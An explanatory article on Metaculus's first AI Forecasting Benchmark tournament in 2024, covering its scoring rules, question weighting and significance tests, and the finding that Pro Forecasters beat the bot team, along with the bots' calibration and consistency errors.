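# Metaculus's first AI Forecasting Benchmark tournament (Q3 2024): bots against Pro Forecasters

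## The 2024 dispute over AI forecasters, and the tournament Metaculus built

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran the first AI Forecasting Benchmark tournament, a contest for forecasting bots, from 8 July to early October 2024. A bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question and submit a probability without human help on that question. Metaculus also paid ten expert human forecasters to answer some of the same questions. Metaculus's report, *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024), found that the median forecast of the ten humans was more accurate than the median forecast of nine top bots by an average of 11.3 points per question, a statistically significant difference.

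Metaculus asks its users for the probabilities of future events. Each question, such as whether all cryptocurrencies together will be worth more than $2 trillion on 29 September 2024, has a fixed wording and a date by which the answer should be clear. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus "resolves" the question as Yes or No and scores the users. It also publishes a community prediction, which combines all users' forecasts on a question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes it as a time-weighted median that does better than most of the people whose forecasts go into it. Metaculus also pays some people, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to forecast. It picks them for an excellent track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

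### Claims of human-level forecasting

During 2024 several groups of researchers announced that language models had matched or surpassed human forecasters. The boldest announcement came in September from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Its paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) described a bot that consisted of little more than two prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a basic news search. *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus forecasters.

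Four members of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, had already posted a detailed reply on 12 September. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* covers the Center's paper and three others. It opens by disclosing a conflict of interest, which is that much of the company's own work would be obsolete if a thin layer of software around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. That is a reason to read the post with some care, but readers can check the figures behind its main objections against the papers.

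Most of those figures are Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions and concluded that it rivalled a human crowd. Nine of the models had no internet access, so the median would usually miss recent news. The paper also defined "equivalent" loosely, counting any two groups whose Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, and FutureSearch pointed out that a forecaster who says 50% to every question would count as equivalent to it.

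FutureSearch called Halawi, Zhang and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) by far the best of the four papers. It objected mainly to the claim in the abstract that the system "nears" the crowd. The system's main Brier score was 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, and elsewhere in the paper a difference of 0.02 is considered large. Hsieh, Fu and Chen, in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), compared their system with prices on Manifold, a prediction-market site. FutureSearch doubted that these markets were a strong human benchmark, because many of them probably had little trading.

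In the Center for AI Safety's case the ranking turned on a statistical adjustment. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review of eleven analyses, gives the numbers for 177 Metaculus questions: 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the human crowd, but only after Platt scaling, a procedure that shifts all of a forecaster's probabilities by one fitted formula. Without it the bot scored 0.0999 and lost. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won had the human forecasts received the same treatment. It also cited Halawi's finding that the result did not hold up on another set of questions. (FutureSearch made a mistake of its own about this paper. The first version of its post said that the Center had compared its bot with five randomly chosen users, and the authors withdrew this after a reader queried it.)

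There was also some disagreement about what should count as superhuman. FutureSearch proposed to call a bot superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd forecast on a large number of randomly selected questions from a good platform. One commenter, kqr, objected that the crowd forecast is itself superhuman, because it routinely beats individual people. FutureSearch answered that a few enthusiastic individuals perform at about the level of the crowd, and that the papers had themselves claimed to match or beat it. In September 2024, FutureSearch estimated that bots could already be better than average or even experienced forecasters, but were very unlikely to be close to the best 2% of Metaculus users or to the crowd.

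### How answers leak into a test on past questions

The Center for AI Safety had tested its bot on questions that had already resolved. Researchers like this method, often called backtesting, because the answers are available immediately and there are thousands of old questions to use. The bot has to forecast as if from an earlier date, and it is hard to keep all information from after that date away from it.

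Later information can get in through the model's training data. If a question resolved before the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end, the model may reproduce the answer. The Center put the cut-off of the GPT-4o model it used at October 2023 and used only questions from after that month. This works as long as the stated date is right and no later material entered the model in further training.

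Keeping later information out of a bot's news search is harder. Suppose that in September 2024 a researcher tests a bot on whether Joe Biden will be the Democratic candidate for president, and tells it to forecast as of early June. The search tool returns an article from June, but the page now has a sidebar of current headlines, one of which names Kamala Harris as the candidate. The bot will then seem to have foreseen that Biden would be replaced. Hsieh and colleagues took this sort of risk when they collected Manifold prices on 15 April 2024, ran their system at some later date, and relied on Google's date filter, which FutureSearch calls unreliable, to exclude newer pages. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) later listed many forms of such "temporal leakage" and concluded that the community should be careful about claims that models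 match or exceed human forecasters. They added that even a test score free of leakage may be a poor guide to real-world forecasting.

Live questions prevent leaks because nobody yet knows the answers, and Metaculus was not alone in making this argument. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) set out a similar scheme, with 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, forecasts from dozens of models, the general public and seasoned forecasters, and scores that arrive as the questions resolve. But a live test of three-month questions takes three months, compared with an afternoon for a backtest, and nobody can repeat it with a better bot once the answers are out.

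Metaculus had opened its tournament two months before the Center's announcement, so the contest was not a response to it. But in September Metaculus published an account of its method that presented the tournament as a way to settle the dispute. Before its own results were in, Metaculus stated that AI did not match experienced forecasters, and it agreed with the political forecaster Nate Silver, who had recently said he doubted that AI would soon replace human forecasters.

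### The questions and the rules

The tournament had over 300 yes-or-no questions. Five to ten opened each day at 10:30 a.m. US Eastern time, and each stayed open to the bots for 24 hours. Some came from the Quarterly Cup, a Metaculus contest for humans only, and some from the main Metaculus feed. Others were existing questions that Metaculus had altered to resolve by early October, or new ones written for the bots, including some on easily checked figures such as US economic indicators.

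Metaculus also normally asks forecasters to predict numbers, such as US GDP growth, by giving a full probability distribution. For the bots, it split these into yes-or-no questions about thresholds, such as whether growth would be above 2% or above 4%. Submitting a distribution through Metaculus's programming interface was rather complicated, and the organisers wanted to test reasoning about the world rather than skill with an interface. Because the answers to threshold questions about the same number are related, six of them provide less information than six separate questions. Metaculus therefore gave related questions a lower weight when it compared the bots with the Pros.

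Only the forecast standing at the end of the 24 hours counted. Metaculus calls this a spot forecast. Scoring only this forecast removed the advantage that users gain elsewhere on the site by forecasting early and updating often, since scores there are averaged over the whole life of a question.

A bot can get a good probability without any reasoning by copying someone else's, and much of the tournament's design was meant to prevent this. Metaculus hid the community prediction while a question was open to the bots, and the Pros worked in a private project that the bots could not see. To be scored, each bot had to post a written rationale with its forecast, but as a private note that became public only after the question closed. Metaculus did not forbid copying, however, and its tournament page allowed bots to use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts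 on Metaculus and other platforms. The organisers relied instead on choosing questions for which an accurate probability would be hard to look up. Metaculus described the same aim in its report on the following quarter, and mentioned financial markets as another place where a bot might find a ready-made answer. The organisers acknowledged that this left a gap when they repeated a question, because the earlier forecasts on it were already public.

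The rules barred owners from entering their bots' probabilities by hand, though they could start the program manually each day. Owners could improve their bots during the contest and test them on closed questions. They could not preview a bot's answer to an open question and then adjust the program, because Metaculus considered this a form of human forecasting. Each person or team could enter one bot, and had to provide its code or a description of how it worked to collect a prize. Metaculus also supplied free templates. The simplest fetched recent news through Perplexity, an AI search service, and sent a single prompt to GPT-4o.

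The human side was smaller. Metaculus paid the ten Pros to forecast on a planned 100 questions, all of which the bots also received. It paid them so that each question would get enough attention, because it wanted the best human benchmark it could get. People typically had one to three days for a question, and only the forecast standing when the community prediction became public counted.

### How the scores work

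All the scores in the tournament are based on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A probability of 100% scores zero, and anything lower scores below zero. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits the penalty by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

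Metaculus rescales the logarithmic score because a score that never rises above zero is awkward to read. The resulting Baseline score compares a forecast with one made in complete ignorance, which on a yes-or-no question is 50%. For such questions it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% therefore scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 100.

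The Peer score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a participant's logarithmic score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. With only two participants, there is just one difference to calculate, and Metaculus calls the result the Head-to-head score. For a bot against the Pros, it is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability), using the probabilities each assigned to what actually happened.

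If a bot forecasts 70% and the Pros forecast 40% on a question that resolves Yes, the bot's Head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.40), or +56.0. If the question resolves No, the score uses the probabilities they gave to No, 30% and 60%, and is 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.60), or −69.3.

| | Resolves Yes | Resolves No |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score of the bot (70%) | +48.5 | −73.7 |
| Baseline score of the Pros (40%) | −32.2 | +26.3 |
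| Head-to-head score of the bot | +56.0 | −69.3 |

The bot loses more if the event doesn't happen than it gains if it does, because the 30% it gave No was half of the Pros' 60%, while the 70% it gave Yes was less than double their 40%. On average, it comes out ahead if the event's real chance is above about 55%. Nobody can determine that chance from a single question, and swings of 50 or 70 points in either direction are ordinary, so detecting an average gap of 11 points takes a large number of questions.

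If a second bot joins at 50% and the question resolves Yes, the first bot's Peer score is +44.8, the average of its leads over the Pros (56.0) and the second bot (33.6). The second bot gets −5.7 and the Pros get −39.1. In the actual tournament, Peer scores compared bots with other bots and determined the ranking and prizes. Metaculus used the Head-to-head score to compare bots with the Pros.

### The prize money

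The tournament had a $30,000 prize pool and was the first of four quarterly rounds with $120,000 in total prizes. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many entrants used, donated credits so that the cost of running a bot would not keep people out.

A bot's total was the sum of its Peer scores over all the questions, with zero for any it missed, and its share of the money was proportional to the square of that total. A bot with a negative total got nothing. Sylvain had announced this rule for all new Metaculus tournaments earlier in 2024, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Squaring rewards persistence. An equally good entrant who joins halfway through collects about a quarter of the full prize, compared with about 39% under the old system. In principle it also rewards gambling, since a very high total earns disproportionately more, while a very low one earns nothing, the same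 as a mildly negative one. Metaculus regards the rule as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

The payouts on Metaculus's third-quarter leaderboard fit the rule that prizes are proportional to squared scores. The winning bot scored 3,833.4 points, or 14.69 million when squared. The squared scores of all the prize-winning bots add up to about 98.4 million, so the winner received 14.9% of the $30,000 pool, or $4,477. The tenth-placed bot scored 2,086.5 points, a little over half the winner's score, and received $1,326, less than a third of the winner's prize. Six of the 55 entries were excluded from the prize calculation, including the fourth-placed bot and the last-placed one, which was Metaculus's own bot running on the older model GPT-3.5.

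A bot called MWG finished second and won $3,572, and histerio finished third and won $3,493. Metaculus singled out both bots again when they finished in the top five of the next round. That round followed the same rule, but the money was much less evenly spread. Metaculus's fourth-quarter leaderboard lists the winner with 4,020.4 points, only 5% more than the winner of the first tournament, but with a prize of $9,658, because the other bots scored so much less.

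## How Metaculus planned to compare bots with Pros, and the September standings

In late September 2024, about two weeks before the last questions resolved, Metaculus explained how it would compare the bots with the Pros. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* argues that a platform should ideally choose its method before it collects any data, because anyone who has the results can usually find a scoring method that supports the answer they prefer. The plan had to account for questions whose answers depend on each other, luck, and the large number of bots, some of which might beat the Pros by chance. Metaculus also tried the method on the questions that had resolved by 22 September and found two bots ahead of the Pros.

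### Weights for related questions

Metaculus illustrated the problem of related questions with mpox, a viral disease. It had asked its users which of 15 countries would confirm infections with one strain, clade I, before 1 January 2025. The answers are related because many of the countries would confirm cases if the strain spread, and most would report none if it stayed contained. If all 15 answers always matched, the set would measure a forecaster's skill no better than one question on whether any new country would confirm a case. In practice the countries differ enough that forecasting each one takes some skill, so the set is worth more than one question but less than 15. Counting it as 15 would treat one good guess about the spread of mpox as 15 successes.

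Metaculus therefore gave each question a weight of at most 1. A question unrelated to any other had a weight of 1. If someone asked the same question 100 times, each copy would have a weight of 1/100, and together they would count as one question.

For a group of N logically linked questions, such as the threshold questions about a single number, the weight of each one is

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

In a group of three questions, log₂(4) is 2, so each question has a weight of 2/4, or 0.5, and the group counts as 1.5 questions. The largest group in the tournament had six questions, each with a weight of about 0.4, so it counts as 2.4 questions.

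| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 |
| 15 (as many as the mpox questions) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 64 (one for each team in a US college basketball championship) | 0.09 | 5.93 |

Metaculus presented the formula as a reasonable choice and did not derive it from data. The formula depends only on the size of the group, so two questions on whether US growth will be above 2% and above 2.1% get the same weights as two on whether it will be above 0% and above 4%, although the first pair is almost a single question. It also discounts small groups rather heavily, since a second linked question adds only 0.06 to the total weight. Metaculus acknowledged that its method does not capture the full pattern of correlations between questions.

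Metaculus weights repeated questions by a simpler rule. The first time it asks a question, the weight is 1, the second time 1/2, the third time 1/3, and so on, so a question asked four times counts as about 2.1 questions. The later versions overlap with the original, and bots can copy the original's public forecasts.

The organisers used their judgment to set weights below 1 for questions that were merely similar. Examples were the questions about the net favourability of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris (the percentage of people with a favourable opinion minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) on 1 September and 1 October. Metaculus conceded that reasonable people might disagree about such weights, but considered them much better than the usual practice of treating every question as independent. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6,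 so 100 questions counted as roughly 70.

The weights changed the ranking of the bots considerably. Metaculus had entered several template bots, which used the same simple prompt with different language models. The GPT-4o version, mf-bot-1, rose from 13th place to 6th. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. RyansAGI, a bot by Metaculus's Ryan Beck, fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concluded that a ranking is still very noisy with 100 questions, and that weights reduce the noise. The first conclusion is well supported, since a modest change in counting should not move a bot 18 places if the ranking is reliable. But the changes in rank alone can't establish the second. To test it, Metaculus would have to check which ranking better predicts how the bots do on new questions.

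### Testing whether a lead is more than luck

To compare a bot with the Pros, Metaculus used only the questions that both had forecast, so a bot that joined a month late was at no disadvantage. It calculated the bot's Head-to-head score against the Pro median on each question, and then applied a weighted version of the t-test, a standard method for judging whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test starts from the assumption that the bot and the Pros are equally skilled, in which case the true average score is zero. The calculation has four steps:

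1. Multiply each Head-to-head score by the weight of its question, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. This is the weighted average.
2. Calculate the weighted standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread around that average.
3. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the sum of the weights. The result, called the standard error, estimates how far luck typically moves the average from its true value.
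4. Look up the critical t value for a 95% interval, using the sum of the weights minus 1 as the "degrees of freedom", and multiply it by the standard error. Adding this to the average and subtracting it from the average gives the two ends of the interval.

The bot was significantly more accurate than the Pros if the whole interval is above zero, and significantly less accurate if it is entirely below zero.

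Suppose a bot leads the Pros by an average of 7 points on questions with a total weight of 47, and its scores have a standard deviation of 71. The standard error is 71 / √47, or about 10.4. With 46 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.01, so the 95% confidence interval extends 21 points in each direction, from −14 to 28. The bot could be better than the Pros or considerably worse. If the 47 came from 67 questions and each counted fully, the same average and spread would give an interval of −10 to 24. The weights make the test more conservative because they reduce the effective sample size.

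The t-test assumes that the scores are independent, follow a bell curve and include no extreme outliers. Weights help with independence. The other two assumptions did not really hold: the Head-to-head scores were fairly symmetrical but had far more extreme values than a bell curve would. Metaculus worried that this would make differences come out as significant too easily in the t-test, so it checked the test against bootstrapping, which does not assume a bell curve.

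Bootstrapping estimates the effect of luck by drawing new samples from the existing scores. A computer picks one of the bot's questions at random, notes the score, puts the question back and picks again, so some questions come up several times and others not at all. In Metaculus's weighted version, a question with a weight of 0.5 is half as likely to come up as one with a weight of 1, and the number of picks equals the sum of the weights. The computer adds up the scores and repeats the procedure many times. If the bot's total is positive in more than 97.5% of the repetitions, the bot counts as more accurate than the Pros. If it is positive in less than 2.5%, the Pros count as more accurate.

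Bootstrapping turned out to be less cautious than the t-test, the opposite of what Metaculus had expected. For mf-bot-3, the template bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude, the t-test interval was −14 to 28 and the bootstrap interval was −8 to 21. Nine bots were significantly worse than the Pros with bootstrapping, compared with eight with the t-test. The difference was greatest for bots with few forecasts. SynapseSeer's questions had a total weight of only 5, and its interval was −115 to 130 with the t-test but −4 to 10 with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can only reuse the scores a bot already has, so a bot with five positive scores and no negative ones will have a positive total in every repetition, even if those scores were due to luck.

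Metaculus was reassured that the t-test and the bootstrap generally agreed, and chose the t-test because its wider intervals made it the safer option. The agreement was not especially close, though. With more than 30 questions, the two methods should normally produce intervals of almost the same width, but the bootstrap interval for mf-bot-3 was about a third narrower, which Metaculus did not explain.

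Neither method can make up for a shortage of questions. An earlier Metaculus simulation, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, gives an idea of how many a fair comparison needs. It used made-up events with known probabilities to compare a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true probability, with forecasters who made random errors. The least accurate of these did worse than the perfect forecaster by an average of 8 points per question on the Head-to-head scale. With 50 questions, that forecaster still came out ahead about 8% of the time. One with half as much random error, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, came out ahead about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a t-test found a significant difference in less than half of the runs. The simulated questions were all independent, so a real tournament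 with related questions would need more.

### Choosing a bot team

Testing many bots at once creates another difficulty, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. Metaculus explained it with coins. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five heads in a row are decent evidence that a particular coin is biased. But if someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three should land heads every time. Similarly, if all 55 bots in the tournament were exactly as good as the Pros, one or two would probably appear significantly better by luck.

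Statisticians have ways to correct for this, but Metaculus took the simpler approach of planning only one comparison, between the median forecast of a team of top bots and the Pro median. It would choose the team using bot-only questions, which the Pros were not asked.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus would first rank the bots by their t statistic (the weighted average score divided by its standard error) as a fraction of the critical t value, and take the top ten. A bot therefore needed a high average over enough questions to make that average credible. Metaculus would then calculate the median forecast for teams of different sizes drawn from those ten, and choose the team whose median was most accurate, again on the bot-only questions. A larger team can cancel out the errors of individual bots, but weaker members may make the median worse.

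In the second stage the following quarter, for example, Metaculus chose a team of one bot because the best single bot outscored the larger teams. It had an average Baseline score of 29.0 on the bot-only questions, compared with 25.1 for a team of three and 26.3 for a team of ten.

*Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) describes the bot-only questions as a qualification tournament. If Metaculus had picked the bots that did best on the final comparison questions, it would have picked them partly for luck and then counted that luck as skill. With separate questions, a bot that qualifies by luck is no more likely than any other bot to be lucky in the final comparison. The Pros had also qualified on other questions, since Metaculus chose them for their past results.

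Metaculus described its main goal as finding out how the best individual bots compare with the combined human forecast, but a median of nine or ten bots can hide one that is much better than the rest. The rule allows a team of one, as happened in the following quarter, but only if that bot alone does better on the bot-only questions than any larger team.

### The standings on 22 September

For the interim standings, Metaculus left out questions that had resolved before their scheduled date. A question on whether an event will happen by the end of September can resolve early only if the event happens, because No is not certain until the month ends. Early resolutions in the middle of a tournament are therefore nearly all Yes, which makes forecasters who give high probabilities to everything look better than they are.

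Metaculus illustrated the bias from early resolutions with a ten-year tournament of 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over the ten years. A perfect forecaster predicts 20% on every question, and an overly optimistic one predicts 50%. After a year, about two questions have resolved, both Yes, and the perfect forecaster has a Baseline score of −132 on each, while the optimist has 0. After ten years, about 20 questions have resolved Yes and 80 No, and the perfect forecaster averages +28, while the optimist still averages 0. Counting each question only from its scheduled date removes this bias. Metaculus's public leaderboard still included the early resolutions at the time.

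By 22 September, a bot that had answered everything had a total weight of only 47 on the questions it shared with the Pros. Most bots were behind the Pro median, and for eight of them the whole confidence interval was below zero. Luck alone would produce only one or two such results among 55 bots. But all the bots were compared with the same Pro forecasts on largely the same questions, so if the Pros had been lucky, many bots would have looked worse.

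Two bots were ahead of the Pros, though neither lead was significant. Metaculus had not expected any bot to be ahead after more than 30 questions. The leader was mf-bot-3, with an interval of −14 to 28, but it ranked only 40th on the leaderboard that compared the bots with each other.

Part of this contrast comes from one question. Metaculus had asked the bots whether Lisa's "Rockstar" would win best K-pop at the 2024 MTV Video Music Awards. The median bot forecast was 62%, but mf-bot-3 forecast 1%. The song won, and mf-bot-3 received a Peer score of −383. Across 100 equally weighted questions, one such score lowers a bot's average by almost 4 points, and mf-bot-3's unweighted average was −5. The Pros had not forecast on this question, so it did not affect the Head-to-head standings. Metaculus attributed the remaining differences between the two rankings to noise. It also observed that its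 template bots did very well on more than 90% of questions and made catastrophically bad forecasts on a few, so a bot's rank can depend heavily on whether one of those few is included.

Metaculus expected a total weight of around 100 for the final comparison, about twice the September total. For a bot with the same spread of scores as in the worked example, that would reduce the lead needed for significance from 21 points to 14. Metaculus predicted that the Pros would beat the bots that quarter, but was unsure whether the difference would be significant at the 95% level. It expected the gap to narrow in later rounds.

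## The October 2024 result and where the bots went wrong

After the last questions resolved, Metaculus made the single comparison it had planned. Liptay reported on 10 October 2024 that the bot team's median forecast scored an average of −11.3 points per question against the Pro median, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.8 to −0.7. The difference was narrowly significant at the 95% level. The p-value was 0.036, so if the two sides had been equally skilled, a gap at least this large in either direction would have occurred by chance about 3.6% of the time.

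The 55 bots competed on "255 weighted questions", of which 113 were used to compare them with the Pros. Both numbers are almost certainly sums of question weights, although Liptay also writes of "a set of 113 questions". In September, Metaculus used "weighted questions" to mean the sum of the weights, and expected that sum to reach around 100 for the comparison with the Pros. This meaning would also explain why the total was only 255 when the tournament had over 300 questions. The bots and Pros therefore shared more than 113 separate questions, perhaps about 160 if the weights averaged 0.7, as they had in September.

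The bot team came from ten candidates, each with an average Peer score above 7 and a total weight of over 100 on the bot-only questions. Metaculus picked these ten by the lower end of each bot's confidence interval, a slightly different measure from the one it had announced (the t statistic as a fraction of the critical value). The same bots tend to do well on both measures, but their order can differ. Metaculus then settled on a team of nine, whose median forecast had an average Baseline score of about 62 on the bot-only questions. A forecaster would get the same score by assigning a 77% probability to the correct answer on every question. Metaculus later attributed this high score to easy questions.

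Metaculus also found later that it had made a mistake in this step and that the best team was all ten bots. It said the error did not materially change the results, and its later reports, including the one by Wilson and Bash, still give the original score and interval. Adding a tenth bot to a median of nine usually changes the median only slightly, but because the interval ends at −0.7, a slight change could affect whether the result is statistically significant.

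### How large the gap was

Liptay illustrated the 11.3-point gap with a series of questions on which the true chance is always 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time. Another forecaster says either 27.5% or 72.5%, at random, and ends up about 11.3 points behind per question on average. On each question, this forecaster finishes either about 37 points ahead or about 60 behind, so the gains don't make up for the losses. When the true chance is 10%, a forecaster loses about the same amount on average by saying either 1.4% or 30%.

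The Head-to-head score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an average of −11.3 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did, for example 71% where the Pros gave 80%.

The scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 57 points, five times the average gap. This estimate and the figures below are reconstructed from the published interval and are not Metaculus's own. The interval extends 10.55 points on either side of its centre. With 112 degrees of freedom the critical t value is 1.98, so the standard error is 10.55 / 1.98, or about 5.3 points. Multiplying that by √113 gives the standard deviation. The average gap is 2.1 standard errors below zero, which agrees with the p-value of 0.036.

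The Pro median was also more accurate than each of the 34 bots that had answered more than half of the questions put to the Pros, counted by weight. The difference was statistically significant for 31 of them. Liptay advised against relying heavily on these comparisons because of the multiple comparisons problem. That problem is a good reason to distrust a bot that seems to beat the Pros, but in the end none of the 34 did, though two bots had been ahead in September.

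### Many small losses and a few large wins

The bots fell behind through many mild losses of up to 30 points rather than a few large ones. They had more large wins than large losses.

This pattern is what one would expect when one side makes more extreme forecasts. The Pros were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Suppose the Pros put an event at 3% and the bots put it at 15%. The bots lose 13 points if the event doesn't happen and gain 161 if it does. If the Pros' 3% is correct, the bots will lose about 8 points per question on average, even though their rare wins will be the largest scores on the chart.

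On the five questions where the bots did worst, they had forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros had been much lower, and the answer was No each time. The bots' forecasts were not especially confident, probably partly because they were medians of nine bots, which one bot's forecast of 99% can hardly move. Against a Pro median of 25%, a forecast of 72% loses 99 points when the event doesn't happen.

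The bots' five best scores came from questions on which the Pros were confident (above 89% or below 11%) and wrong. The Pros made this kind of error when Metaculus asked, in early September 2024, whether China's youth unemployment rate for August would be above 18.0%. Metaculus's page *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives the Pros' forecast as 6% and the bots' as 62%. The rate was above 18.0%. According to Metaculus, the Pros had relied on the usual seasonal decline, while the bots correctly anticipated that a steep rise in July might continue.

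Liptay considered whether such misses meant the Pros were generally overconfident, and concluded that the bots had more likely been lucky. He based this on how often the Pros' confident forecasts came true across all the questions.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts from lowest to highest, divided them into five equal groups, and compared each group's average forecast with the share of its questions that resolved Yes.

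In the Pros' lowest group, the average forecast was 2%, and none of the events happened. In their highest group, the average was 83%, and 72% of the events happened. Liptay called this reasonably good calibration. The 11-point shortfall in the highest group suggests some overconfidence, but it could easily be luck because each group contained at most a few dozen questions.

The bots' forecasts were too high. Events they put at 29% happened only 12% of the time. Metaculus calls this a positive bias. This mistake is easy to make on a forecasting site because most questions ask about a change or notable event, and most of those don't occur. Metaculus later reported that about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No.

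A simple formula can reduce this bias. Liptay suggested one that would turn a forecast of 30% into 20%, for example, and observed that many individual bots could be improved in the same way. If events in the 29% group happen 12% of the time, lowering those forecasts to 20% would gain about 6 points per question. That group was only a fifth of the forecasts, so correcting it alone would raise the overall average by little more than a point, though the bots were too high elsewhere as well. The Center for AI Safety had made a broadly similar adjustment to its own bot. A fair test requires fitting the formula to earlier questions, because fitting it to the questions being scored uses their answers.

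### Discrimination

A good forecaster needs more than good calibration. If 30% of all questions resolve Yes, someone who forecasts 30% on every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are more likely to resolve Yes. Metaculus therefore also measured discrimination, the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on those that resolved No, which is zero for this forecaster.

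The Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bot team. The Pros' forecasts were well below 50% on the No questions and slightly above it on the Yes questions. The bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did. Liptay took the bots' smaller gap between Yes and No questions to mean that they knew less than the Pros.

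That is probably right, but the measure depends both on how well a forecaster distinguishes Yes questions from No questions and on how far its forecasts are from 50%. A bot that gave 60% to every question that resolved Yes and 40% to every question that resolved No would sort them perfectly, but its discrimination would be only 20 points. Using a formula to push those forecasts to 90% and 10% would raise the figure to 80 without adding any information. Since the bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros, some of their shortfall may come from that alone. A measure of only whether a forecaster ranked the Yes questions above the No questions would remove this effect.

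However, a fixed adjustment can't correct for missing information. If a bot forecasts 30% on two questions because it missed news that makes one likely and the other almost impossible, the adjustment moves both forecasts by the same amount. The five worst questions look more like cases of missing information, because the bots were on the wrong side of 50% and the Pros were not.

### Probabilities that did not add up

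Metaculus asked some questions in logically linked groups to find out whether the bots paid attention to the numbers in them. People often don't. Psychologists call this scope neglect, and it would lead a forecaster to give much the same answer whether a question mentions $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion. One group concerned the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024:

- A: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
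- B: Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- C: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

If A is true, the value must be either above $2 trillion or between the two limits, so either B or C is true. They can't both be true. The probabilities of B and C must therefore add up to the probability of A:

P(B) + P(C) = P(A)

For the bot team, P(B) + P(C) was on average 1.24 times P(A), so if the team gave A 60%, B and C would add up to about 74%. Most individual bots were considerably worse. The ratio for the Pro median was 1.02, and each of the ten Pros was individually consistent. The 2% gap presumably arises because the medians of several consistent sets of forecasts need not add up exactly.

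Metaculus divided the possible values of China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 into four ranges and asked about each one separately. Exactly one of the four questions had to resolve Yes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the combined forecasts of the bots that answered added up to about 186%. The forecasts were 35% for a rate of 16.0 or lower on Metaculus' *Will China's youth unemployment rate be less than or equal to 16.0* (2024), 33.6% for a rate above 16.0 and up to 17.0 on Metaculus' *Will China's youth unemployment rate be greater than 16.0* (2024), 55% for a rate above 17.0 and up to 18.0 on Metaculus' *Will China's youth unemployment rate be greater than 17.0* (2024), and 62% for a rate above 18.0 on Metaculus' *Will China's youth unemployment rate be greater than 18.0 for August 2024?* (2024).

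This makes the bots' win on the last question less impressive. Scaling the four forecasts down to add up to 100% turns the bots' 62% into 33%. That is still much better than the Pros' 6%, so the bots deserve some credit for taking a further rise seriously. But nearly half of their forecast came from rating every range as fairly likely, which would normally lose them points on the three ranges that turn out to be wrong. The bot whose reasoning Metaculus quotes as an example of this success ran on GPT-3.5 and finished last in the tournament.

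A bot can fairly easily fix inconsistent forecasts by looking at the linked questions together and rescaling its forecasts until they fit, but most bots handled each question separately. Phil Godzin, a software engineer whose bot won the following tournament, had a language model group related questions and forecast them in batches. He suspected that much of his success came from this. Rescaling cannot show which of the original forecasts was wrong, though, so a consistent bot can still be badly mistaken about the value of cryptocurrencies.

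### One prompt on three language models

Metaculus's three template bots differed only in their language model, which was GPT-4o for mf-bot-1, GPT-3.5 for mf-bot-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for mf-bot-3. Wilson and Bash print a 2025 version of the prompt, which Metaculus describes as largely unchanged over the series. The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview, along with the question, the exact conditions for resolving it, a summary of the news and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes.

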